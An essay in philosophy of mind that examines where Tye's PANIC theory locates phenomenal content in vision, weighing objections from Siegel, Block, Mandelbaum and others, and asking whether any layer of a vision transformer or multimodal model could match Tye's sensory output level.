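# Where Phenomenal Content Would Lie in a Vision Model: Tye's Sensory Output Level, from Marr's Sketch to Multimodal Networks

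## Phenomenal content, sensory modules and vision models

Michael Tye, a British philosopher of mind, proposed in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995) that what an experience is like for the person having it is a matter of what it represents. On his theory, only representations at the point where the specialised processing of the senses ends and conceptual thought begins count. In vision, these resemble the vision scientist David Marr's two-and-a-half-D sketch, which describes the visible surfaces in front of a viewer by their depth, slant and edges. Tye later rejected the theory in this form, but its claim about where in the mind experience arises is definite enough to compare with particular systems.

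Artificial neural networks that process images also work in stages, and engineers can record the numbers at every stage, which nobody can do with a human brain. We can therefore ask whether any stage fits Tye's description. The question requires some terms from philosophy and machine learning, which one example can introduce.

Suppose a person looks at an unfamiliar object on a table and cannot say what it is. The object is flat, with light and dark stripes, and its top edge leans away from the viewer. An AI model given a photograph taken from the same position also fails to name it correctly. To the person, the top edge still looks further away than the bottom one, the stripes crowd together towards the top, and the dark stripes have a particular shade of brown that the person could tell apart from similar shades but has no word for. We would have to measure the model's internal numbers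 to find out whether they carry information about the tilt, the spacing and the shade.

### Experience and representation

The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what it is like for a subject to undergo it. Tye's entry *Qualia* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone in a paint shop, for whom staring at a bright turquoise patch is very different from staring at a dull brown one. That difference is one of phenomenal character. Picking up information through eyes or a camera, and acting on it, need not involve phenomenal character. Frankish (2005), in the Open University textbook *Consciousness*, gives the example of Cog, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could identify faces, follow moving objects and guide its hands using its cameras. Frankish wrote that nobody seriously thought Cog had conscious visual experiences of the human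 sort.

Experiences also have *representational content*, meaning that they present the world as being a certain way. Tye, in *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain*, explains this through correctness conditions. An experience is accurate if the scene is the way it looks to the viewer, and inaccurate otherwise. The experience of the person at the table is accurate only if a surface in front of them leans back. If the surface were instead an upright board painted with converging stripes, the experience would misrepresent it. Philosophers call a state with such content *intentional*. In this use, the word means that the state is about something, which need not exist, and has nothing to do with intending to do something.

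*Representationalism* is the view that the phenomenal character of an experience consists in its representational content, or at least that content of the right kind determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) gives the example of a man who sees a ripe tomato in good light and another who hallucinates a tomato just like it. On the representationalist account, both men visually represent the redness of a tomato out in the world. The second man's tomato doesn't exist, so the redness he represents belongs to nothing real, and representationalists need not posit a red thing inside his head.

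The same entry sorts the view by strength. Weak representationalists say only that sensory states necessarily have representational content, which allows for other ingredients. Pure representationalists would say that representing something is enough by itself, but almost nobody holds this view, because representation often occurs without the corresponding experience. People represent redness when they say the word "red", send it in Morse code or point to a colour chip. A carpenter's note that gives the angle of the striped object represents its tilt, but there is nothing it is like to be the note. Strong representationalists, including Tye, hold that representation *of a certain kind* suffices. They must then specify that kind in functional or other materialist terms, without introducing a new sort of property.

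### Tye's four conditions

Tye's specification is called PANIC, for poised, abstract, nonconceptual intentional content. Tye calls content that meets all four conditions *phenomenal content* and identifies phenomenal character with it. "Intentional" means only that the content is about something, so the other three conditions distinguish phenomenal content from other intentional content. Frankish reprints the pages of the 1995 book in which Tye discusses each condition in turn.

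Content is *poised* when it belongs to the output of a sensory module and is "ready and in position to make a direct impact on the belief/desire system". It need not have that impact. If the person at the table is busy with a phone call, or lacks a concept the belief requires, they may form no belief about the object, even though the content was available to produce one.

*Abstract* content involves no particular object. The experience would have the same character if someone swapped the striped thing for an exact duplicate while the person blinked, or if the person were hallucinating. In the later essay, Tye states the content of such experiences in an existential form, that there is a surface with certain features before the viewer.

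Content is *nonconceptual*, in Tye's sense, when the subject need not have concepts that match the features in it. His main example is colour. A 1950 dictionary of colour contains 7,056 samples and 4,000 colour names, but by some estimates people can discriminate about ten million colours. They have neither a name nor a stored memory for most of these. Yet an experience of one shade of red can differ from an experience of a shade two steps away, even if the subject could not pick out either shade again the next day. The brown of the dark stripes is another example.

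The later essay gives what Tye calls the usual definition. A visual experience has nonconceptual content if and only if it has correctness conditions and its subject need not possess the concepts used in the standard statement of those conditions. (Tye thinks this needs tightening, and philosophers dispute how.) On the standard view of belief, by contrast, a statement of what someone believes may use only concepts that the believer has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the example of someone who believes that their car is parked in the driveway. A description of that belief in the language of particle physics would get its content wrong, even if it picked out the state of affairs that makes the belief true, because the owner does not think of the car in those terms. If Tye is right, this restriction does not apply to reports of what someone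 experiences. "A surface slanting back at forty degrees" can correctly report what the person at the table experiences, whether or not that person has the concept of a degree.

Beliefs have no phenomenal character on this theory, because they are conceptual and lie inside the cognitive system instead of supplying its inputs. Phenomenal content includes whichever features the outputs of the sensory modules represent, and Tye treats the question of which features those are as empirical. He conjectures that for perception they include being an edge, being a corner, being square and being some exact shade of red. In a note to the later essay, he adds a surface's orientation, its distance and its position relative to the viewer. He also allows that the list could differ for creatures with different sensory equipment.

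### Modules and encapsulation

Tye's account relies heavily on the notion of a sensory module, which comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor's 1983 book described information flowing through three kinds of mechanism. Transducers, such as those in the retina, convert light or sound into a usable signal without adding or removing information. Input systems use this signal to infer how objects are arranged in the world. Central systems then form beliefs from these hypotheses. Fodor argued that input systems are modules and that central systems are not.

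Fodor gave nine marks of a module. It deals with a restricted subject matter, runs whether or not the person wants it to, works fast (within about half a second), gives the rest of the mind little access to its intermediate steps, and delivers fairly shallow outputs. It has its own neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic timetable. The ninth mark, which he treated as close to essential, is *encapsulation*. A system counts as a module if it has most of the nine to an appreciable degree.

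A process is encapsulated to the extent that it cannot draw on information in the system beyond its inputs and its own store. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Viewers who have measured the lines and know they are equal still see one as longer. Suppose a friend tells the person at the table that the striped object is an upright board with a trick pattern on it. If the process that computes slant is encapsulated, the board will still look tilted even if the person believes the friend.

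A process can be closed to one source of information and open to another. In the McGurk effect, people watch a film of a mouth pronouncing "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". If a single system for perceiving speech produces the effect, that system takes in lip movements as well as sound, but it could still be closed to what the listener believes about the film. Descriptions of models that combine pictures and text likewise need to specify whether a given stage is closed to the wording of the question, earlier parts of a conversation, or general knowledge from training.

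Tye and Fodor hold similar views about the intermediate steps in a module. Tye wrote that representations inside a module supply information for its output but are not themselves sensory, so experience arises only with the output. They differ more on what that output contains. Fodor suggested that visual object recognition might produce outputs in everyday categories such as *dog* and *chair*, whereas the outputs Tye has in mind are free of concepts. So the output of a module in Fodor's sense is not necessarily the level that Tye describes.

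### From a picture to vectors

A *vision encoder* is a neural network that turns an image into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) for other components to use. One widely used design is the vision transformer. If the picture of the striped object measures 224 by 224 pixels, a typical vision transformer cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch consists of 768 numbers, because each of its 256 pixels has a value for red, green and blue. The encoder multiplies these numbers by a matrix learned in training to get the patch's vector. It then adds a second vector that depends on the patch's position in the grid, because the later steps would otherwise have no information about where in the picture each patch came from.

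At this point the vector for a patch reflects only that patch's position and pixels, which might show part of a dark stripe and part of a light one. Tilt is hard to compute from such a vector because it shows mostly in how the stripes narrow from one patch to the next. *Attention* combines information from different patches. For each patch i, the network computes a score against every patch j and converts the scores into positive weights w(i,j) that add up to 1. It then computes the sum of w(i,j) · v(j) over all j, where v(j) is a vector computed from patch j. The vector for a patch near the top of the object can therefore include information about the wider stripes lower down. After attention, a small network processes each patch's vector separately.

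One round of attention and separate processing makes up a *layer*, and an encoder commonly has a dozen or more of them in a row. A layer does not replace the vectors that it receives. It computes a change and adds it:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

In this formula, x(l) stands for the patch vectors that enter layer l, and f for what the layer computes from them. Each layer has its own f. In most designs, attention and the small network make separate additions, which the formula combines into one. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the final vectors equal the initial vectors plus the changes from all the layers.

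Whatever one layer adds to this *running sum* remains there for all later layers, unless one of them cancels it. If layer 3 adds the spacing of the stripes, that spacing may still be present at layer 12, alongside quite different results. So although the layers come in a strict order, their contents need not divide into levels that begin and end at particular layers.

Encoders are not usually trained specifically to compute tilt. Training adjusts the numbers in an encoder's matrices until it does well at some task, such as matching pictures to captions or filling in hidden parts of a picture, and any information about surfaces in its vectors is a by-product. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a small model that they train to read a given property from a network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. To test for tilt, they would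 run pictures of surfaces with known tilt through the unaltered encoder, record the vectors at one layer, and fit a simple function, often a linear one, from vectors to tilt. If the function also predicts the tilt in pictures that were not used to fit it, the vectors at that layer carry tilt in a form that is easy to extract. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where tilt becomes readable and whether it stays so. A successful probe does not show whether any later component uses the tilt, and readiness for use is part of what Tye means by "poised".

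### Joining pictures to language

A *multimodal model* accepts more than one kind of input, most often images and text. A common design joins a vision encoder to a language model, which produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. A *connector* between them converts the encoder's vectors into the kind that the language model takes in for words. The language model then processes a single sequence containing the vectors from the picture and those for a typed question, such as which edge of the object is nearer. It is usually a transformer too, with its own layers and running sum, so it continues to process the picture after the encoder has finished. Other models use *early fusion*, in which patches and words pass through one shared network from the start or nearly so, and there may be no separate encoder.

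The striped object raises three questions. The first is what makes a level the sensory output level. In Tye's picture of human vision, that level has a certain content (surfaces, edges and shades, without names), lies at the end of a module and is ready for use in thought. These features might not occur together in another kind of system, and we would then need to know which of them matters. The second question is whether any layer of a model matches the description. Probes and related experiments can provide direct evidence on this, but a matching layer would not show that the model is conscious, or that there is anything it is like for the model to process the picture. The third is what early fusion implies for a theory that places phenomenal content exactly at the boundary between sensory processing and thought. In early fusion, patches of the object and words of the question can mix from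 the first layers on, so the network may contain no boundary between sensory processing and whatever in it corresponds to thought.

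## Where Tye puts phenomenal content and what he leaves out

In the passage from *Ten Problems of Consciousness* that Frankish reprints, Tye places phenomenal content in the output of a sensory module, poised for use in thought. So any tilt that the person at the table experiences must already be represented in the visual module's output, before the person forms any belief about it.

In the same passage, Tye assigns modules to bodily sensations, moods and basic emotions as well as to the senses. The output level is therefore a position in the flow of information, and vision, hearing and pain each have their own output level. Marr's sketch is only a candidate for the output level in vision.

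### A map of surfaces

Tye calls the outputs of the modules "maplike". In the 1995 book he models the visual map as an array, a grid in which each cell stands for one line of sight from the viewer. Symbols in a cell give the features of whatever surface lies on that line. For a line that runs to the middle of a dark stripe, the entries might be:

A(d) = (50 cm away, slanting back 40°, this exact brown, no edge)

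Here d is the direction of the line. The words and units are only our notation. The cell for a line that passes just over the object and reaches the wall would contain a much larger distance, and a cell between the two would record an edge.

Together the cells represent that there is a surface with these features in this direction, another with those features in that direction, and so on. No cell names a particular object, so the content is abstract in Tye's sense. A set of sentences would need one stating that the top edge is further away than the bottom one, but an array needs only the distances in two cells. Those distances also stand in many other relations that the person never thinks about.

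Tye drew on Marr, who divided vision into stages. An early stage, the primal sketch, records where the light reaching the eye changes sharply in intensity. The two-and-a-half-D sketch comes next. A later stage describes the three-dimensional shape of whole objects independently of viewpoint, which Marr needed to explain how people recognise a thing from any side. Tye's map is relative to the viewer and covers only the surfaces in view, so it belongs with the two-and-a-half-D sketch.

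The match is fairly loose, though. Marr's sketch is mainly about the geometry of surfaces, and Tye adds their exact shades. His list of features also includes being square, which no single cell can represent because squareness depends on how the edges in many cells are related. The array would need some way to mark which cells belong together. Tye also says that visual experiences represent change, continuity and succession, which a map of one moment cannot do. If the striped object rolls across the table, for example, its movement is part of how the scene looks.

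### More in the map than in belief

If experience lies in the module's output, people should be able to experience more than they form beliefs about. Tye's evidence that they do is a 1960 memory experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds. When he asked them to report as many letters as possible, they could identify at most a third of the twelve. In another condition, he played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared to tell people which row to report, and they typically got at least three of its four letters right. They did not know the row in advance, so information about the letters in every row must have outlasted the display.

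Tye argues that this short-lived memory is part of how things look, not just a store that people consult without experiencing anything. When Sperling brightened the field after the letters vanished, people identified fewer of them, much as they would have trouble reading projected text while the room lights came up. People also say they saw all twelve letters, and saw them equally well.

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan thinks such impressions are an illusion, like the impression that a refrigerator light is always on. People find detail wherever they check, so they assume it was there before they checked. Tye answers with Sperling's result. The letters have already gone when the tone sounds, so people cannot get the missing detail by looking at the display again. But this answer works only if people experienced the stored information. The brightness result supports that claim without proving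 it, since a bright field might also disrupt a store that nobody experiences.

Sperling's result also leaves open what the map contains, because people could work out a letter's identity after the tone from short strokes and their positions. Tye finds it plausible that the memory includes whole shapes even in the rows that people ignore, but he notes that this is not the standard view in psychology and that his argument does not need it.

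### Light intensity and tigers

Tye excludes registrations of light intensity from phenomenal content because they occur inside the module, below the output level, and cannot directly affect beliefs. Cells in the retina respond to the amount of light that reaches them, and the visual system uses differences in intensity to find edges and work out shades. A pale stripe in shadow can look pale even when it sends less light to the eye than a dark stripe under a lamp. The content of these registrations may well be abstract and nonconceptual, so the exclusion rests entirely on the requirement that phenomenal content be poised. Lighting can still be part of phenomenal content if the output map represents it, for example by representing a surface as being in shadow.

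Tye places beliefs and judgements above the sensory output level. The person at the table can look at a dark stripe and think "that brown", but Tye holds that the concept contributes nothing to the phenomenal character of the experience. He treats seeing *that* something is the case as a combination of visual sensations and a belief. When someone sees that an animal is a tiger, the sensations represent a striped orange shape at a certain distance, and the belief is that the animal is a tiger.

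Tye excludes tigers from the visual part because of how he thinks sensory states get their content. A sensory state represents the feature it tracks, meaning roughly that in optimal conditions the state occurs when, and because, that feature is present. An animal could look exactly like a tiger without being one. In good light and at close range, it would produce the same sensory state as a tiger, so Tye concludes that the state tracks the look they share. A state can track an exact shade of brown, however, because any surface that matched it in every way relevant to vision would be that brown.

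An opponent can accept the lookalike cases and say that the experience represents a tiger both times, wrongly when the animal is an impostor. The disagreement is then about what counts as optimal conditions. Tye's conclusion follows if they include only lighting, distance and healthy eyes, but a visual state could track tigers if they also include living somewhere without impostors.

Tye leaves the list of features to empirical research because a module's output depends on what its receptors take in and how it processes that input. He imagines aliens with microscopic vision whose visual states respond to the genetic make-up of tigers. The feature of being a tiger would be part of their phenomenal content, and we could not say what seeing a tiger was like for them.

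The aliens would represent tigers without needing the concept of a tiger, so content can be nonconceptual without being simple. Human phenomenal content excludes tigers only because, Tye supposes, human visual modules do not output them. If Fodor was right that vision outputs categories such as *dog*, Tye would have to ask whether a viewer needs the concept of a dog to have that output. If not, human phenomenal content would include dogs.

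One of Tye's own later examples is hard to fit within the limit. In an experiment by the psychologist John Grimes, a computer changed the words outside the centre of a reader's gaze into nonsense characters. Readers didn't notice, and the screen seemed to them to be full of words. Tye thinks the brain filled in the experience itself. If so, the experience must represent words or some pattern typical of words, and it is hard to see how entries for shade, slant and edges could do this for letters the eyes never picked up.

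### The pine trees

The philosopher Susanna Siegel has argued that visual experience does represent kinds. In her best-known example, someone who has never learned to tell pines from other trees takes a job cutting down the pines in a mixed wood. After some weeks the pines stand out at a glance. Siegel argues in four steps:

1. What it is like overall to look at the pines has changed.
2. If so, the visual experience has changed, and not only the thoughts and feelings that go with it.
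3. If what the visual experience is like has changed, so has what it represents.
4. If what it represents has changed, it now represents the property of being a pine tree.

Tye cannot reject step 3, because he identifies phenomenal character with phenomenal content. He has to resist somewhere else.

Step 1 relies on a comparison across several weeks, and Tye's discussion of colour gives some reason to distrust it. People who see two patches of colour in quick succession are bad at judging whether the shades are the same or minimally different, so someone's memory of exactly how bark looked last month can't be very reliable. But the claimed change is that the pines stand out, which is much coarser than a change between neighbouring shades, so I don't expect many people to give up step 1 on this ground.

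The more promising reply targets steps 2 and 4. The National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010) sets it out using a puzzle picture that looks meaningless until the viewer works out what it shows. The viewer then mentally rotates the picture 90 degrees, and a black bar that had seemed to be part of the figure becomes background. The viewer feels a small burst of pleasure, and the name "Tim" comes to mind as a sound. These changes are all sensory or bodily, so the experience need not also represent the picture's meaning.

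The same applies to the pines. The learner's visual system may come to group needles into clusters and branches into a typical outline, and attention may go straight to the bark. The learner may also hear the word "pine" in their head and feel a sense of familiarity. Grouping changes the visual content without adding kinds, such as pine, to it, which blocks step 4. The word and the feeling lie outside the visual experience, which blocks step 2.

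Judgement is the weakest part of this reply. Siegel imagines telling an expert that the forest is a hologram. The expert stops believing the pines are there, but the scene could still look the same. If the belief had changed how the trees looked, losing it should reverse the change. This objection doesn't apply to grouping, which, like the Müller-Lyer illusion, can persist whatever the viewer believes.

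However, grouping raises its own problem. Pines differ in size and outline, so a pattern that covers most of them and few other trees would have to be quite abstract. An experience that represented this pattern would not represent pines, but it would go well beyond Marr's sketch. Tye would therefore have to accept complicated shapes as part of phenomenal content in order to exclude the kind pine.

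The reply also lets knowledge affect the output of a sensory module. Tye allows something similar for pain. Joggers reportedly ran faster in a pleasant wood than on a track, apparently because their limbs hurt less. He suggests that higher brain centres partly close a gate in the spinal cord, so that less information about damage gets through. But a gate controls only the amount of information, whereas regrouping a picture changes what the output represents. In *The Phenomenal Content of Experience*, Raftopoulos and Müller give a stricter definition, which confines phenomenal content to what perceptual mechanisms retrieve from a scene without using concepts. On their definition, a regrouping that depended on knowing what the picture showed would seem to fall outside phenomenal content, and the reply would no longer explain the change in experience.

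### Ambiguous figures and a learned language

Ambiguous figures avoid the problem of memory, because the change takes only a moment and the viewer can reverse it. Some of them fit Tye's account well. A line drawing of a cube seems to flip when a different face looks nearer, which is a change in the distances in the array. When a drawing switches between a vase and two faces, the edges that belonged to one region now belong to the other, and the first region becomes background.

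The duck-rabbit is harder, since its outline seems to stay at the same distance and keep the same shape. A defender of Tye can say that attention moves from the bill to the rabbit's mouth, or that the viewer groups the parts around a different front. A square standing on one corner is harder still, because people can see it as either a tilted square or an upright diamond while its edges and angles stay where they are. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed that the viewer picks up symmetry about lines through the middles of the sides when the figure looks like a square, and about lines through the corners when it looks like a diamond. These symmetries could be nonconceptual content, since a viewer can notice that the figure looks balanced without having the concept of symmetry.

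Macpherson (2000), in *Representational Theories of Phenomenal Character*, discusses Peacocke's kinds of content and still concludes that two experiences of an ambiguous figure can have the same content but different phenomenal character. If she is right about the nonconceptual content Tye has in mind, he must either raise the upper limit, so that experience represents the figure as a square or as a diamond, or give up the claim that content and character are identical. Appealing to attention helps him only if a shift of attention also changes what the experience represents.

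The same issue arises in hearing. A language seems quite different to someone who has learned it, though the sounds can be identical. *Cognitive Phenomenology* gives the standard reply, that someone who understands the language hears pauses and patterns of stress that a newcomer misses, and probably has mental images to go with the words. The point about pauses is convincing, because fluent speech often has no silence between words. A listener who hears separate words therefore has a differently organised auditory experience, just as the viewer of the puzzle picture has a differently organised visual experience.

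It works less well when the listener understands the language throughout. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can mean that the relatives are boring or that going to see them is. A listener can switch between the two meanings while the words, pauses and stress stay the same. If the switch changes what hearing the sentence is like, Tye can explain the change only by imagery and feelings, and some people report neither. He could also deny that anything changes. Tye noted in *Philosophical Problems of Consciousness* (2007) that some philosophers believe in an experience of understanding a story, while others insist that only perceptual and bodily experiences accompany understanding. *Cognitive Phenomenology* describes the debate at this point as largely a clash of intuitions.

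A defender of this reply can attribute almost any difference people report to grouping, attention, imagery or feeling. To test the reply, we would need to measure these separately, hold them fixed, and see whether people still reported a difference. Introspection alone cannot do that, so the contrast cases leave the upper limit uncertain but do not show that Tye put it in the wrong place.

### Tye's later views

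Tye continued to defend the PANIC theory in *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000). His later essay on nonconceptual content changes how he describes the content of experience. Believing that coriander is a spice differs from believing that cilantro is a spice, though both names refer to the same plant. He argues that experience has no such differences. Its content is a possible state of affairs consisting of properties and relations in the world, and how someone thinks of those properties is not part of it. He calls this *robustly nonconceptual* content. The change makes the content of experience less like that of thought, but it does not lower the limit on how high-level the properties in experience can be, because a state of affairs could in principle include the property of being a tiger.

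He later made a larger change and identified phenomenal character with the qualities that experiences represent. On this view, the phenomenal character of an experience of red is redness itself, a quality of surfaces. The dispute over pines and tigers remains, because we would still need to know which qualities a visual experience can represent. Tye's descriptions of ordinary cases also stayed much the same. In *The puzzle of transparency*, Tye (2015) describes the experience of seeing an apple as one of "a red, round, bulgy shape", with no mention of apples in its content.

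Tye's most recent position, panpsychism, affects the lower end of the theory more. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, Tye (2023) explains how he came to accept this view, which holds that consciousness, or some element of it, belongs to the basic constituents of matter. If that is true, consciousness does not first arise at the output of a sensory module. The output could still determine what a person's visual experience is of, and the 1995 account of surfaces, edges and shades could answer that narrower question.

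## What makes one level the right one

Tye describes the output of the visual module in several ways at once, and he assumes that they all pick out the same stage. When he says that a person experiences the tilt of the striped object because the module's output represents it, he relies on at least five criteria:

1. The representation is the last one that the module produces.
2. The module is encapsulated, so it produces the representation without consulting the viewer's beliefs.
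3. The representation is directly available for forming beliefs and desires.
4. Its content is nonconceptual.
5. It matches what viewers report when they attend to how things look.

Tye's word "poised" covers both being the last stage and being available to belief. Encapsulation is part of Fodor's notion of a module, and Tye uses introspection as evidence. The tilt of the striped object plausibly meets all five criteria. Other things the visual system represents meet only some of them, and in those cases the location of phenomenal content depends on which criterion we use.

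### Each criterion by itself

Whether a representation is the last stage of a module depends on how we count modules. Suppose one system computes a map of surfaces and passes it to a second, which recognises objects by their shape. The map is the output of the first module if we count the systems as two modules, but an intermediate step if we count them as one, in which case Tye would say that it isn't sensory. Both descriptions are of the same processes in the viewer's head, so we would need some further fact to choose between them, such as whether the viewer can form beliefs from the map before the second system has finished.

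All visual processing is encapsulated from the retina up to the first stage that beliefs can influence. This includes the registering of light intensity, which Tye excludes from phenomenal content, so encapsulation gives at best an upper limit on where the right level lies.

Availability to belief is too broad a test for phenomenal content unless we restrict it to the senses. Someone who remembers leaving an umbrella in the hall can use that information to form further beliefs without having any sensory experience of the umbrella. Even within vision, a fluent reader can use the identity of a printed word in forming beliefs about as readily as the shapes of its letters.

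Nonconceptual content extends down to stages that nobody experiences. Raftopoulos and Müller point out that natural languages cannot describe what some early visual processes represent, so the content of those processes is nonconceptual. Philosophers disagree about how far up nonconceptual content extends. Peacocke and José Luis Bermúdez include objects' viewpoint-independent shapes, which belong to Marr's last stage. Raftopoulos and Müller exclude these shapes because, on their reading of the evidence, the visual system cannot compute them without cognition.

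Choosing by introspection means including whatever seems to belong to how things look, and people disagree about what does. *Rich or Thin?* (Siegel and Byrne 2015) opens with an example in which you step into a lift and the man already inside tenses, clutches his belongings and avoids your eyes. You might say that you see his discomfort, or that you see his posture and infer the discomfort. Looking more carefully doesn't obviously settle the matter. In *The Defective Armchair*, a reply to Tye, Ned Block argues that first-person judgements can mislead when philosophers use them alone, but are valuable in combination with experiments. Tye combines the two when he uses Sperling's letter experiment.

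### Whether vision delivers "dog"

Fodor described the outputs of modules as shallow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two senses of the word, that an output takes little computation to produce and that its information is fairly general. For vision, Fodor suggested basic categories, such as *dog* rather than *poodle* or *animal*. A basic category is roughly the most general one whose members still look alike, so a system could recognize a dog by its shape without knowing much about dogs.

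A visual module that classified an object as a dog could be fully encapsulated. But if classifying it involves using the concept of a dog, the module's last stage is conceptual. Two of Tye's criteria, that phenomenal content is the output of a sensory module and that it is nonconceptual, then select different levels.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Seeing and Conceptualizing* (2018) that the outputs of perception are conceptual, citing how fast people categorise what they see. The psychologist Mary Potter and her colleagues published the main experiment in 2014. They showed people sequences of six or twelve photographs with no gaps in between, each lasting 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds. Just before or just after the sequence, people read a short description, such as "smiling couple", and said whether any photograph had fitted it. They did better than chance at every speed, even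 when the photographs lasted 13 milliseconds and the description came afterwards.

Signals from a picture take about 40 milliseconds to reach the first visual area of the cortex, according to Raftopoulos and Müller. At the fastest presentation speed, three more photographs have appeared by then. Potter's group concluded that a single forward pass through the visual system can be enough to identify a picture. If so, thought has no time to influence the process through feedback, and the categorising must happen within perception. Mandelbaum further argues that if people can match a category to a verbal description, thought can use that category, so it is a concept.

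Two other psychologists, Maguire and Howe, disputed the timing in 2016. A photograph with large smooth areas may not fully erase the visual trace of the one before it, so the visual system could keep using that trace after the earlier picture had left the screen. They repeated the experiment with patterns designed to remove such traces. At 27 milliseconds per picture, they found no sign that people could detect the described picture. Potter's shortest times may therefore understate how long the visual system had to work on each picture.

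The second dispute is about what the result would show if the timing held up. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, replies that fast categorisation can be perceptual without being conceptual. On his view, the visual system has its own categories, which group things by how they look and need not play any part in reasoning. His main evidence is that babies group hues into colour categories but do not normally use concepts of colour. In Potter's experiment, then, the forward pass might sort a photograph into a perceptual category, and the viewer might apply the concept of a smiling couple only when answering. The 13 milliseconds limited how long each picture was visible, not how long people had to think about the description.

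Block's reply seems right about this experiment, because the response that Potter measured certainly involved concepts but wasn't fast. But it doesn't refute Mandelbaum's conclusion, which depends partly on what a concept is. Tye mentions a demanding standard from the philosopher Gareth Evans, on which a thinker who has certain concepts can think any thought formed by combining them. A category used only to sort pictures would fail this test. A visual category of dogs could still be a concept if any category that can be used directly in thought counts as one.

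Tye could use Block's distinction to keep the last stage nonconceptual, but he would have to accept a higher upper limit. Block argues that people perceive some high-level properties, including being a face, causation and number, directly rather than by way of colours and shapes. He doesn't include everything that people recognise by sight. For instance, he says he can visually recognise a pipe wrench without seeing it as one. Even so, the properties he includes go well beyond Marr's sketch.

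### Surfaces that guide the hand

The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that human vision divides into two systems. The ventral stream runs from the primary visual cortex to the lower part of the temporal lobe and supports recognition and conscious experience. The dorsal stream runs to the back of the parietal lobe and controls skilled movements, such as reaching and grasping.

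*The Psychofunctionalist Argument Against Nonconceptualism* reviews the evidence from patients. Judging by what she says, DF, whose ventral stream is damaged, cannot consciously see an object's shape, size or orientation. Yet she opens her hand to the right width when she reaches for an object, and she can turn a card to the correct angle to post it through a slot. People with damage to the dorsal stream can have the opposite problem, optic ataxia. They describe objects accurately but miss them when they reach, and turn the card to the wrong angle.

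Goodale and Milner assign different parts of an ordinary action to the two streams. If the person at the table picks up the striped object, the ventral stream helps them choose it and plan the action. The dorsal stream then sets the width and angle of the grip and corrects the movement as it happens.

The kind of representation that the dorsal stream uses makes this awkward for Tye. Raftopoulos and Müller describe it as a viewer-centred representation of surfaces, with their size, shape and orientation, which the visual system gets from the scene without help from higher processing. This is very close to the two-and-a-half-D sketch. It comes at the end of a specialised process, beliefs play no part in producing it, and it requires no concepts. But most of the dorsal stream's work happens outside awareness, though Raftopoulos and Müller allow for exceptions. So a representation that the person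 doesn't experience could meet the first, second and fourth criteria.

Tye can exclude the dorsal representation because it adjusts the hand but is not in a position to affect beliefs, which is why DF can post the card but cannot say which way the slot runs. The case therefore supports Tye's requirement that phenomenal content be poised, and it shows that surface content alone isn't enough to identify the output level.

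Relying on availability creates a different problem, however. *The Psychofunctionalist Argument* uses the same findings to argue that visual experience is conceptual after all. The argument has four steps:

1. What makes a state a visual experience is its causal role, as our best empirical psychology describes it.
2. If Goodale and Milner are right, visual experiences cause judgements and beliefs, and little else.
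3. Judgements and beliefs require concepts.
4. A creature without the relevant concepts therefore cannot have a state with the causal role of a visual experience, and so cannot have the experience.

The characteristic effect of seeing a red triangle is the belief that there is a red triangle. Someone without the concepts *red* and *triangle* could not form that belief and so, on this argument, could not have the experience either.

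The paper illustrates the step from role to requirement with a toy theory of pain in which tissue damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes an upset stomach. If the whole chain defines pain, a creature without a stomach cannot be in pain. The paper acknowledges that this result may be implausible, and the same doubt applies to experience and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if organisms without concepts have any representational states, the contents of those states must be nonconceptual. A defender of step 4 must deny that such organisms have visual experiences.

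*Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* applies a similar point directly to the PANIC theory. If the content of an experience must be poised to affect the central cognitive system, the subject must already have the concepts to form the matching beliefs. But then it is unclear what it means to call that content nonconceptual.

Tye allows content to be poised even in someone who lacks the concept, so "poised" must mean that the content would affect the person's beliefs if they had the right concepts. If we could add new brain connections as well as concepts, even registrations of light intensity could affect beliefs directly, and Tye's lower limit would disappear. He therefore needs a rule that lets us add concepts but no new connections. In humans this rule is workable for colour words, since learning a name for a shade presumably leaves most of the visual system unchanged. It works less well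 for Siegel's pine trees, where learning the concept may go along with changes in the visual system.

### Beliefs about the scene

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known defence of encapsulation in 1999. He argued that beliefs and goals cannot affect processing within early vision. They can only direct attention beforehand and influence how people recognise and judge the results afterwards. He took the output of early vision to be a description of the layout and edges of visible surfaces, detailed enough for people to look up known objects in memory by their shape. Of all the accounts discussed here, this one comes closest to giving Tye what he needs, because it places naming the object after the encapsulated stage.

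Many psychologists have reported that beliefs, desires and abilities change how things look. In one study of slant, a feature on Tye's list, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper than people without one did. If the backpack changed how the hill looked, the slant recorded in the visual map would depend partly on how much effort the climb would take.

The psychologist Frank Durgin and his colleagues suspected that people had guessed the experiment's purpose and given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. They told some participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring muscle activity. Those participants gave about the same estimates as people with no backpack, so the original result probably reflects how people answered rather than what they saw.

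In a 2016 review, the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that faults of this sort affect the whole literature. One of their own tests for such faults was based on an earlier study, in which people who had recalled doing something unethical rated the room as darker than people who had recalled a good deed did. Firestone and Scholl replaced the rating scale with a row of grey patches and had people choose the one that matched the room. If guilt makes everything look darker, it should darken the patches too, and the two effects should cancel out. People who had recalled an unethical deed still chose darker patches, so a change in how the room looked cannot explain the difference.

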